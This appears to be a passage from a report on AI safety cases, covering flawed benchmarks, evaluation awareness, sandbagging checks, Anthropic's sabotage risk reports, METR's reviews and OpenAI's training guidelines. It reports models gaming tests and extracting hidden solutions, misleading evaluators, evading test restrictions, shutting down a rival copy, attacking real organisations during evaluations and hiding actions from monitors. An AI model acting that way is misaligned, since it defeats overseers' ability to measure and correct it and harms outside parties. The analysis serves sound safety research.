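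That was an extreme case, which affected one model in ten. When Berriche and colleagues changed only the rule for extracting an answer from the model's text, the median effect was 1.3 points. Anyone who reads the outputs will notice a page of blank answers, but a developer who hopes for a low score has less reason to read them. The audit is weaker evidence about capture-the-flag exercises, because four of the eight benchmarks consist almost entirely of questions about facts. The 23.8% error rate among the answers checked in the key can't be applied to the benchmarks as a whole, because Berriche and colleagues checked only answers that most of the models had disputed, and used an automated checker.

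Fewer public audits cover biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that some tests on genetic sequences may overstate a model's ability, because the model can solve them from simple statistics such as sequence length. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) audits two scientific benchmarks, one of them in computational biology. Wang and colleagues used its list of 24 confirmed defects in a set of 50 biology tasks already labelled "Verified".

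A test can also be incomplete without containing errors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a new model's results on a test of practical virology knowledge, but leaves out 172 of the 279 questions because they require images. The model did very well on the other 107, which is reason enough for concern. If it had done badly, the missing questions would have left a large gap in any inability argument. The report also states that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

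The tests that matter most for safety could have lower or higher error rates than these benchmarks. Capture-the-flag exercises leave little room for grading errors. But developers keep many dangerous tasks secret, so fewer people can find the faults. Although SWE-bench Verified was public and nearly every developer used it, OpenAI still took 18 months to publish its audit.

### When a model cheats

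Even if every task is sound, evaluators have to decide how to turn the results into a measurement. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had trouble with this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested, exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions.

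| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the attempts with cheating removed data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

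METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring honest work, but in a safety case it can understate the model's abilities, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task without it. Counting cheating as success can overstate them, because finding a solution someone left in the environment doesn't show that the model could have produced it. A safety case should also treat the cheating itself as a result, because a model that finds and exploits bugs in its test environment has shown some of the skill that developers must rule out to argue that it can't carry out cyberattacks.

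Mistakes in the analysis can be smaller and harder to see. In March 2026, METR fixed an error in the statistical model behind its time horizons, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. The error had overstated their ability, so it erred on the side of caution for an inability argument. It was also small compared with the uncertainty METR already reported. In January, after METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the main estimate. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. That same month, one of the method's main authors wrote in a post for METR that many people overstate how precise the figures are.

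### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation, unlike most errors in test questions, can only make a model look weaker. There are few direct measurements of how much weaker. One comes from early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems with a programming tool. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that Epoch AI, using its own software, got only 11% from the same model.

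Elicitation may not explain the whole difference, because the two organisations may have used different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions one version of the benchmark with 180 problems and another with 290. If elicitation did explain the whole difference, an evaluator using Epoch's setup would have missed two-thirds of what the model could do. The effect of elicitation may therefore be large, but developers can't use this comparison to correct the results of other tests, because the gap depends on the model, the task and the tools.

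*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers do too little to elicit their models' capabilities and publish too little for outsiders to judge how much they have missed. Anthropic has acknowledged weak elicitation on at least one test, which measured whether a model could choose the best moments for harmful actions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company's report on that model called it "under-elicited" on this test, and he recommends assuming that future models have the ability. That seems right for a safety case, because a poor score under weak elicitation is hardly any evidence of inability.

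*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. Reviewers could then challenge a developer's assumption that its elicitation was adequate, but they would still need access to the model to find out whether a different method draws out more capability.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, makes this harder. Needham and colleagues measured it in 2025 by showing models transcripts from tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the real test as the more likely test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human readers and 50% for random guessing.

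Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In 2025, Anthropic examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal signals associated with recognising tests. The model misbehaved more in some cases, which suggests that it had behaved better partly because it recognised the test. Suppressing the signals could have affected other behaviour too, so the experiment doesn't reliably measure how badly the model would behave in real use.

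Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report found that the company's more recent models still sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company said that models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, because the methods for measuring this awareness are imperfect. It has tried to make its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company. But if detected awareness falls as the tests become more realistic, the models may be recognising fewer tests, or they may only have stopped mentioning that they suspect one.

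For an inability argument, the main danger is sandbagging. To look for it in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. If this review had found no sandbagging, the 3/*p* rule would imply with 95% confidence that recognisable sandbagging occurred in fewer than 0.3% of transcripts. The same result would be much weaker evidence about sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text. Mowshowitz objects that the check relies on the model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag and never reveal it. That is plausible for a clumsy model, but a more capable one could hide its intention better, which would make the check less useful as the risk grows.

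### Single questions and refusals

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on gaps in safety evaluations. Many tests check whether a model refuses a single harmful question. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) describes Anthropic's example of a user who seeks help with a romance scam by claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a partner. Each question may look harmless on its own. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

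Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of giving an inappropriate answer to each message, independently of the others. The chance of at least one inappropriate answer in five messages is then 23%. Real users also learn from each refusal, so later messages may be more dangerous than the first. A safety case that reports a 5% failure rate from single questions would understate the risk that a determined user gets what they want.

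High refusal rates can also mislead because a model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on a test of refusals but fails someone who needs support. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic as writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and warns that scores can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and the order of the options.

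AI judges, which developers use because people can't read every answer, add their own errors. Anthropic notes that they can favour longer answers or models from the same company, and may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it includes a warning. This last error makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic recommends comparing the judges with human experts. One model agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time on a different task, judging proposals for AI safety research, according to Kumari. Agreement with experts is a useful check, though experts can also disagree with each other.

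### Tests that reached real organisations

Developers also assume that a test can't harm anyone, which proved false several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the agents could not reach outside systems or communicate with each other. Business Standard reports that the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it.

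Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. It had assumed that the test environments were isolated, but they were misconfigured. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from the letter. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. The models may have believed that the targets were part of the exercise, in which case evaluation awareness is dangerous even when a model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

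These incidents undermine safety cases in two ways. If a model can get outside information, its score no longer measures what the evaluators intended. The harm also happened during testing, so a safety case written only for release would have come too late to prevent it. A developer needs a separate argument that the test is safe, and can't base that argument on the test's results.

Anthropic has since tightened its procedures. It temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, and Ryan reports that it now monitors in real time the tests that need web search. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and kept some closed until people could review them. These precautions make testing safer but can make the results less informative. A model without internet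 access may fail at tasks it could complete for a real attacker, and models may more easily recognise an unusually restricted environment as a test.

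## What published AI safety arguments claim and what outside reviewers found

Test results become part of a safety case only when a developer uses them to argue that a model is safe enough. AI companies have published few such arguments at length. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) says that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic called its own examples sketches. Its later risk reports come closer to full safety cases, and outside reviewers have examined them in varying depth.

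Google DeepMind's safety case is narrower. It covers one danger, a model secretly pursuing its own goals, and argues only that the model lacks the ability to do so. That argument fails once a model does well on the tests of that ability. Anthropic's reports also rely on claims about the model's goals and the safeguards around it, and developers will need such claims more as models improve.

### Anthropic's pilot report

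In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover deliberate misuse by people. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company wrote it as practice for obligations it might have later. Opus 4 was already in use, so no release decision depended on the argument.

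Anthropic based its conclusion on three main claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

To support the first claim, Anthropic cited Opus 4's frequent errors on long programming tasks and its similarity to earlier, unreliable models. The model still made occasional mistakes in two- and three-digit arithmetic, and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up.

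Three tests supported the second claim. In one, Opus 4 had to complete a harmless task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Whenever it reasoned in writing first, it mentioned the secret task, which made it easy to catch. In another, it had to do machine-learning research badly on purpose without a weaker monitor noticing. It usually either revealed the sabotage or did the work adequately. The third required it to misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. It did very poorly, though somewhat better when it could easily tell monitored situations from unmonitored ones. Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't highly confident in its elicitation on any of the three.

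The evidence for the third claim included an audit of the model's behaviour, monitoring of its use inside the company, and trials in which auditors tried to find the faults in models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

Anthropic then examined nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or distorting decisions inside a major government. It was least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets to harm its developer, but it considered this the least closely connected to catastrophe.

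Anthropic wrote in the report that the risk could rise substantially if any one of the four factors its argument relies on weakened: the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the monitoring and security around it. Anthropic also expected that models might be able to subvert many of its tests in the fairly near future.

It gave no probability because it didn't think anyone understood the nine routes well enough for its staff to agree on one. That is honest, but Ord and colleagues' formula needs a claimed risk to start from. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and no later event could show that either reading was wrong.

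### What METR saw and what it disputed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) draws on material beyond the public text: the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of the test data, and internal evidence about the model's abilities. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the report's conclusion seemed to depend on.

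One item on the checklist concerned the model's written reasoning. If trainers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Readers could not have discovered this from the original text alone, because the mistake was in the facts Anthropic supplied.

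METR's access still had limits. It had planned to check Anthropic's answers for misstatements by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview when it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

The final review contains nine minor and three significant objections, and none that METR considered serious enough to overturn the conclusion. An earlier version had 17 minor and six significant ones. The difference doesn't tell us how many Anthropic fixed, since some of the final objections were new. The most important ones were about these steps:

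| Step in Anthropic's argument | METR's objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Users can easily trick the model, which suggests limits on the complexity of what it can do | The two are largely unrelated | Minor |
| A model would gain little by pretending to be weak | It could hide its abilities while waiting for a better opportunity | Minor |
| Auditors found the faults in deliberately misaligned models | Those faults were common and easy to trigger, unlike subtle ones | Minor |
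| The model could not hide bad motives without reasoning about them in writing | Training might have taught it to do so without written reasoning | Significant |
| Evaluation awareness did not distort the tests of its goals | Recognising a test may be too simple to need written reasoning | Significant |
| Some kinds of sabotage would require complex actions | Anthropic did not explain how it judged the complexity | Significant |

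The objection about evaluation awareness shows that Anthropic's second claim could be true and still support the third much less than Anthropic thought. Anthropic trusted its tests of the model's goals partly because a model that couldn't hide its reasoning would have revealed any attempt to fool them. But the second claim covers only complex tasks. If noticing a test and behaving well is a simple habit, the model could pass every test of its goals without leaving suspicious reasoning behind, even though it would fail at an elaborate plot.

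METR also questioned the evidence about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by cheating. Anthropic had trained against the cheating it caught, which could have taught the model to cheat more discreetly. The company replied that detected cheating and mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had declined at the same rate, and that a model learning to hide its cheating should have stopped mentioning it sooner. METR answered that nobody knows what rates to expect in either case.

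METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It fully agreed with the first claim and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Where it found Anthropic's reasoning too confident, it relied instead on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities. Anthropic had cited both, so METR accepted the conclusion for only some of Anthropic's reasons.

The reasons that held up under METR's criticism are mostly arguments that the model lacks the ability to cause harm, and these will fail first as models improve. METR recommended finding ways to establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Eight months later, it could not robustly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities.

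### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic again concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers two versions of the report, one from 11 February and one that Anthropic shared on 3 March, because METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the March version. METR found the evidence in the March version generally clear but thought more analysis would have helped in some places.

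METR objected more strongly to the section on automating AI research in Anthropic's broader February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) criticised the section's use of survey evidence because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. This omission resembles a missed attack route in the cyber example, and better tests of full automation would not reveal it. The review covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the later Claude Mythos Preview, so anyone citing METR's opinion has to check which model and version it concerns.

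The rating stayed the same until the summer. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the company had rated the alignment risk of a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as very low and had found nothing newly concerning in Opus 5. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes Anthropic as adding that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low".

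The September system card says that the risk *remains* low, as set out in a risk report from August, although comparing the two system cards might suggest that Opus 5.5 had worse tendencies than Opus 5. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic published the risk report on 14 August and raised its rating from February's "very low". The report mainly assesses Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2.

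ITmedia attributes the change largely to behaviour in tests that Anthropic designed to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around restrictions in the test environment. In one experiment, several copies of Claude shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. ITmedia also mentions results from cybersecurity tests, some of which Anthropic redacted, and greater concern that a model could conceal its actions from monitors. None of this behaviour occurred in ordinary use, but it weakens the earlier claims that the models lacked the skill to deceive anyone and had no inclination to try.

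Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims about misalignment instead of three, and the emphasis has moved:

| Question | Opus 4, 2025 | Mythos 5 and Model 2, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can it do complex work? | Unreliable at highly complex tasks | No main claim that it can't |
| Can it act secretly? | Not reliably, on complex tasks | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Does it have dangerous goals? | Unlikely to have stable ones | Expected harm from known misalignment is low; unknown severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely |
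| Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? | Not one of the three main claims | Likely for known misalignment; "somewhat likely" for the unknown, pervasive kind |

Safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to stop the worst case, so the argument depends heavily on that case being very unlikely. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence that it is: experience with its earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the training these models received, and tests of their behaviour. It judges that each line alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that the four together make it "very unlikely".

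Combining evidence this way makes sense if the four lines are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 50% probability that the model is severely misaligned, and that the four lines would separately reduce it to 10%, 30%, 30% and 10%. Together they reduce it to about 0.2% if they are independent, but only to 10% if they all repeat the same information. If safeguards fail 40% of the time, the chance that a model is severely misaligned and also gets past them is about 0.1% in the first case and 4% in the second. The chance of a catastrophe is lower still, because more would have to go wrong. A reader can't tell from the word "low" which figure is closer to the truth.

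In practice, the tests and the experience with earlier models probably overlap as evidence, because Anthropic judged its earlier models partly by tests of their behaviour too. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If so, both are weaker evidence than they seem. It also lists three other limitations: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and some misalignment may appear only in particular situations that testers don't find.

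METR reviewed the misalignment section in October with much less information than in 2025, even though the rating had risen. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. In 2025, however, METR had caught the error about training pressure by asking for information beyond the report, and a reviewer who works from the text alone is unlikely to catch a similar one. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced broader access for independent evaluators.

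Anthropic also included a review by Claude. That may help to find inconsistencies, but it is poor evidence on whether Claude is hiding something.

Mowshowitz had doubted that these reports would be useful, but he changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that the company disclosed alarming information it could have withheld, and that he found the 186-page document moderately reassuring, provided Anthropic hadn't silently left out the worst. Leveson would raise the same condition, and only someone with access to the unpublished evidence can check whether it holds.

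Anthropic also applies the argument in its August report to Opus 5.5, which it released about five weeks after the report. Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Anthropic's strongest earlier models on many tests. Reusing an argument is sensible when little has changed, but somebody has to show that nothing important has, because a new version can invalidate an old assumption, as happened with the 737 MAX.

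### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI has concentrated on the process for writing safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, OpenAI wrote, these documents would be full safety cases, but it acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard because unexpected behaviour can emerge at each new level of capability.

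The safety case would cover containment, live monitoring, and training that discourages misconduct. The Indian Express reports a requirement that the automated graders scoring a model not see its step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions. This addresses the problem METR had found at Anthropic. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of the models' actions and set limits on evaluation awareness beyond which training can't go ahead.

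An article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review a safety case. A colleague looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate it, such as a security flaw, the company must be ready to pause all affected runs. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

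These rules would address several failures from the older industries. The Nimrod's advisers signed off on reports they hadn't read, whereas at least one person has to engage with the argument to write a dissent report. Tepco could postpone acting on its new tsunami estimate because nothing required it to stop operating the plant in the meantime. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and may share the belief that training should continue. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

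In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list of aspirations that would put developers far ahead of where they are now. He doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about relying on lists of risks. He would also count attempted misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because blocked attempts are more common than successful ones, so they provide more evidence about the model.

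David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has left the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argued in an essay on 3 October that AI companies need the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports, and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He thinks rules are not the main problem. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Requiring a dissent report won't help much if its author has only an afternoon to write it.

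In November, OpenAI published an account of its procedures, but this is not a safety case for a particular model. The company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests showed that the model was more deceptive and tended to exceed its instructions. This shows that test results can lead OpenAI to hold back a model, but not that a written argument led to the decision.

Outsiders will soon examine some of the underlying claims. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, for work that it said would complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

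- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke them to do so.
- They have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

This is close to the basic structure of a safety argument. The last claim also helps support the other three, because finding no attempts means little if nobody could have detected them.

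### The York critique and its reworked case

Feakins and colleagues, the York researchers who complained that AI developers start their safety cases too late, also list ways AI researchers have departed from established practice. Clymer and colleagues proposed turning safety-case arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases exist to give engineers a flexible alternative to fixed rules, and that they should change as the system does. Hilton and colleagues implied that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable AI systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the reverse may be true, because the less anyone understands a dangerous system, the more its safety depends on the people running it. The findings of the Nimrod and Fukushima inquiries support this view.

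Clymer and colleagues recommended that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object, pointing out that engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This objection is less convincing, because that history doesn't show that the two would work badly together. BlackBerry QNX's engineers benefited from arguing both sides, and OpenAI's dissent report has a similar purpose.

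Feakins and colleagues at York also answer Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They say he is describing safety cases done badly, since a proper one collects evidence about risk throughout development. This defends the method but not the documents AI companies have produced.

As an illustration, Feakins and colleagues rework two examples from the AI literature into one safety case. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case addresses two dangerous events under this claim. One is that the model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing its own. For each event, the argument covers the controls during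 development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each control.

In the weapons example, a model knows about such weapons because its training data include information about them, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a named "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The owner must also accept side effects, such as the tendency of human feedback to make a model flatter its users.

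For deceptive alignment, they cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, whose training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They treat this as an implicit argument that risk has been reduced, and treat what remains as risk the developer may choose to accept. Whether under 1% is acceptable depends on how often the model has a chance to scheme. At a rate of 1%, a million opportunities would produce 10,000 attempts. The figure also comes from tests, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

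The reworked case improves on an argument that consists only of tests. A reviewer can see what the developer did to prevent each danger and ask whether it was enough, and can criticise decisions made long before release. It would still not justify releasing a model. Feakins and colleagues offer it as an illustration and take the evidence from published research on various systems, not from one real model. The case also covers only two dangerous events and omits a serious cyberattack, so it can't support a claim about catastrophe in general. The cyber template has the same completeness problem.

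The method also has trouble with the largest harms. Feakins and colleagues note that a risk assessment multiplies probability by severity, and that the severity of human extinction seems infinite. They suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop reducing risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in risk is worth any cost, so the operator could never stop. The principle works only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe, as Ord and colleagues did for the particle colliders.

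AI researchers can reply that some traditional methods don't fit their systems, and the York group partly agrees. It expects many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, and doubts that mathematical proof is practical for such complex models. It also acknowledges that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss safety throughout a system's life. Developers have moved in the direction the critics wanted. Anthropic's August report includes an argument about how the company trained its models, and OpenAI's guidelines apply before and during training. Neither company has yet shown the continuous record, from design to retirement, that Feakins and colleagues expect.

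### Have events tested any of these arguments?

None of these documents is a complete safety case that has been tested against real events. Google DeepMind's covers a single danger. Anthropic's pilot set no numerical limit on risk and came after the model's release. Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews both draw on evidence that the public can't see. OpenAI has described only a procedure, and the York case is only an illustration.

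Several months without a catastrophe are almost no evidence for or against a risk rating of "very low". The breaches of real organisations that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 don't refute that rating, because nothing catastrophic followed, but they did refute an assumption about isolated test environments that safety arguments commonly depend on. For now, events can test the premises of these arguments much better than their conclusions, so developers have good reason to publish the premises in enough detail for others to check them.

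The documents are also too few to give an error rate. Even if reviewers had found all five sound (Google DeepMind's safety case and Anthropic's pilot, report on Opus 4.6 and two risk reports from 2026), the true share of unsound arguments could still be as high as 45%. At that rate, five sound arguments in a row would turn up about one time in 20. This estimate assumes that the reviewers miss nothing and that the five arguments are independent, but four come from Anthropic, which has developed a single line of argument through successive versions. Companies also choose which arguments to publish, and may withhold those that turned out badly.

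Most of these arguments also concern models that were probably too limited to cause a catastrophe on their own. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4 largely for that reason, though it doubted several steps in the argument. Even a badly flawed argument that a weak model is safe would usually reach a true conclusion, so counting false conclusions would make the arguments look more reliable than they are.

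## Methods for finding flaws within a safety case

METR found weak steps in Anthropic's reports by reading closely and asking for more evidence. Engineers have also proposed more systematic methods, such as listing every reason the argument might be wrong, having a computer check its logic, calculating how much confidence it deserves, or asking a language model to criticise it. All of these are plausible, but hardly anyone has measured whether they reduce mistakes in a safety case.

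### Searching for defeaters

Engineers usually support the claims in a safety case by collecting reasons to believe them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed eliminative argumentation, in which engineers collect reasons to doubt the claims and try to remove each one. An engineer who has removed eight of ten doubts about a claim reports "eight out of ten". This doesn't mean the claim has an 80% probability of being true, because the two remaining doubts may be the serious ones, and the count leaves out any doubt that nobody thought of.

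Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater. In the cyber example, the developer claims that the model lacks the ability to attack, and offers its failure on the test tasks as evidence. A reviewer could object in three ways:

- Rebutting the claim: another laboratory has got the same model to carry out such an attack.
- Undermining the evidence: the test software cut off the model's answers and recorded blanks.
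- Undercutting the inference: the model recognised the test and failed on purpose.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, has three stages, and the search for defeaters is the second. The safety case's writers first build a positive case, giving every step an explicit side-claim to justify it. They and their critics then look for defeaters. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. The goal is an argument so thoroughly challenged that no credible doubt could still change the decision.

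Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. This rule would have stopped the Nimrod's safety case, which left 40% of its hazards open. But the ministry's team could have avoided the rule by calling the open hazards minor, much as it rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable".

Suppose a reviewer of the cyber example objects that the evaluators gave the model ten attempts at each task, while an attacker could make a thousand. The developer repeats the tests with a thousand attempts and the model still fails, which answers the objection. The reviewer then points out that a hostile state could train the model on secret examples of real attacks. The developer trains it on the best public examples, and its score barely changes. This answers only part of the objection, because the developer can't obtain the secret examples. Assurance 2.0 calls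 the unanswered part a residual doubt. The developer must estimate how likely and how harmful the problem would be, and someone must explicitly accept the risk.

Barrett and colleagues had trouble applying this to the claim that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day. They thought a defeater to this claim would probably hold, because attackers hide what they do and some security flaws go unnoticed for a long time. To continue the exercise, they assumed that monitoring would eventually detect every attack, and that the only doubt was a minor one about how soon. They then had to assess the risk from late detection, but nobody can say how much harm a new kind of attack will do. They suggest arguing instead that the surrounding systems could withstand such an attack and recover. Their exercise also shows how easily a serious doubt can be turned into a minor one by assumption.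 They stated their assumption openly, but a developer close to a launch date might not.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. This seems to depend on whether the reader had already allowed for the defeater. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in the cyber argument, and 4 of the 10 percentage points of doubt concern weak elicitation alone. Ruling out weak elicitation raises confidence to 0.90/0.96, or about 94%. A reader who had never considered weak elicitation should become less confident when they first hear of it, and a good answer may only restore their original confidence.

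The best evidence for searching this way comes from BlackBerry QNX, where engineers who argued that their product was unsafe found problems that earlier safety cases had missed. Reviewers who checked the logic of Google DeepMind's safety case listed ten defeaters that the company had not noted. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found the system might launch by accident. Someone involved partly credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. No other team spent the same effort on an ordinary review in any of these cases, so we can't tell how much the method helped beyond providing extra hours and a fresh look.

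### A checklist of defeaters

Reviewers can only raise doubts that occur to them, so a list of common ones might help. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* sorts published doubts, called defeaters, into seven categories and illustrates them mostly with examples about small drones. Many defeaters begin with "unless". For example, a drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. The cyber examples in this table are new.

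| Category | Drone example | A counterpart in the cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The battery is healthy because it has never had a fault | The list of attack routes is complete because nobody has suggested another |
| Contextual | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery | Users connect the model to tools that the developer never tested |
| Evidence validity | Tests of the highest safe wind speed left out turbulence | The exercises leave out attacks that take several days |
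| Requirements | The interference detector isn't sensitive enough | The limit on harm counts money but not deaths |
| Structural | The transmitter fails and has no backup | One fault disables both the monitor and the access controls |
| Adversarial | Somebody jams the radio link | Somebody steals the model and trains it further |
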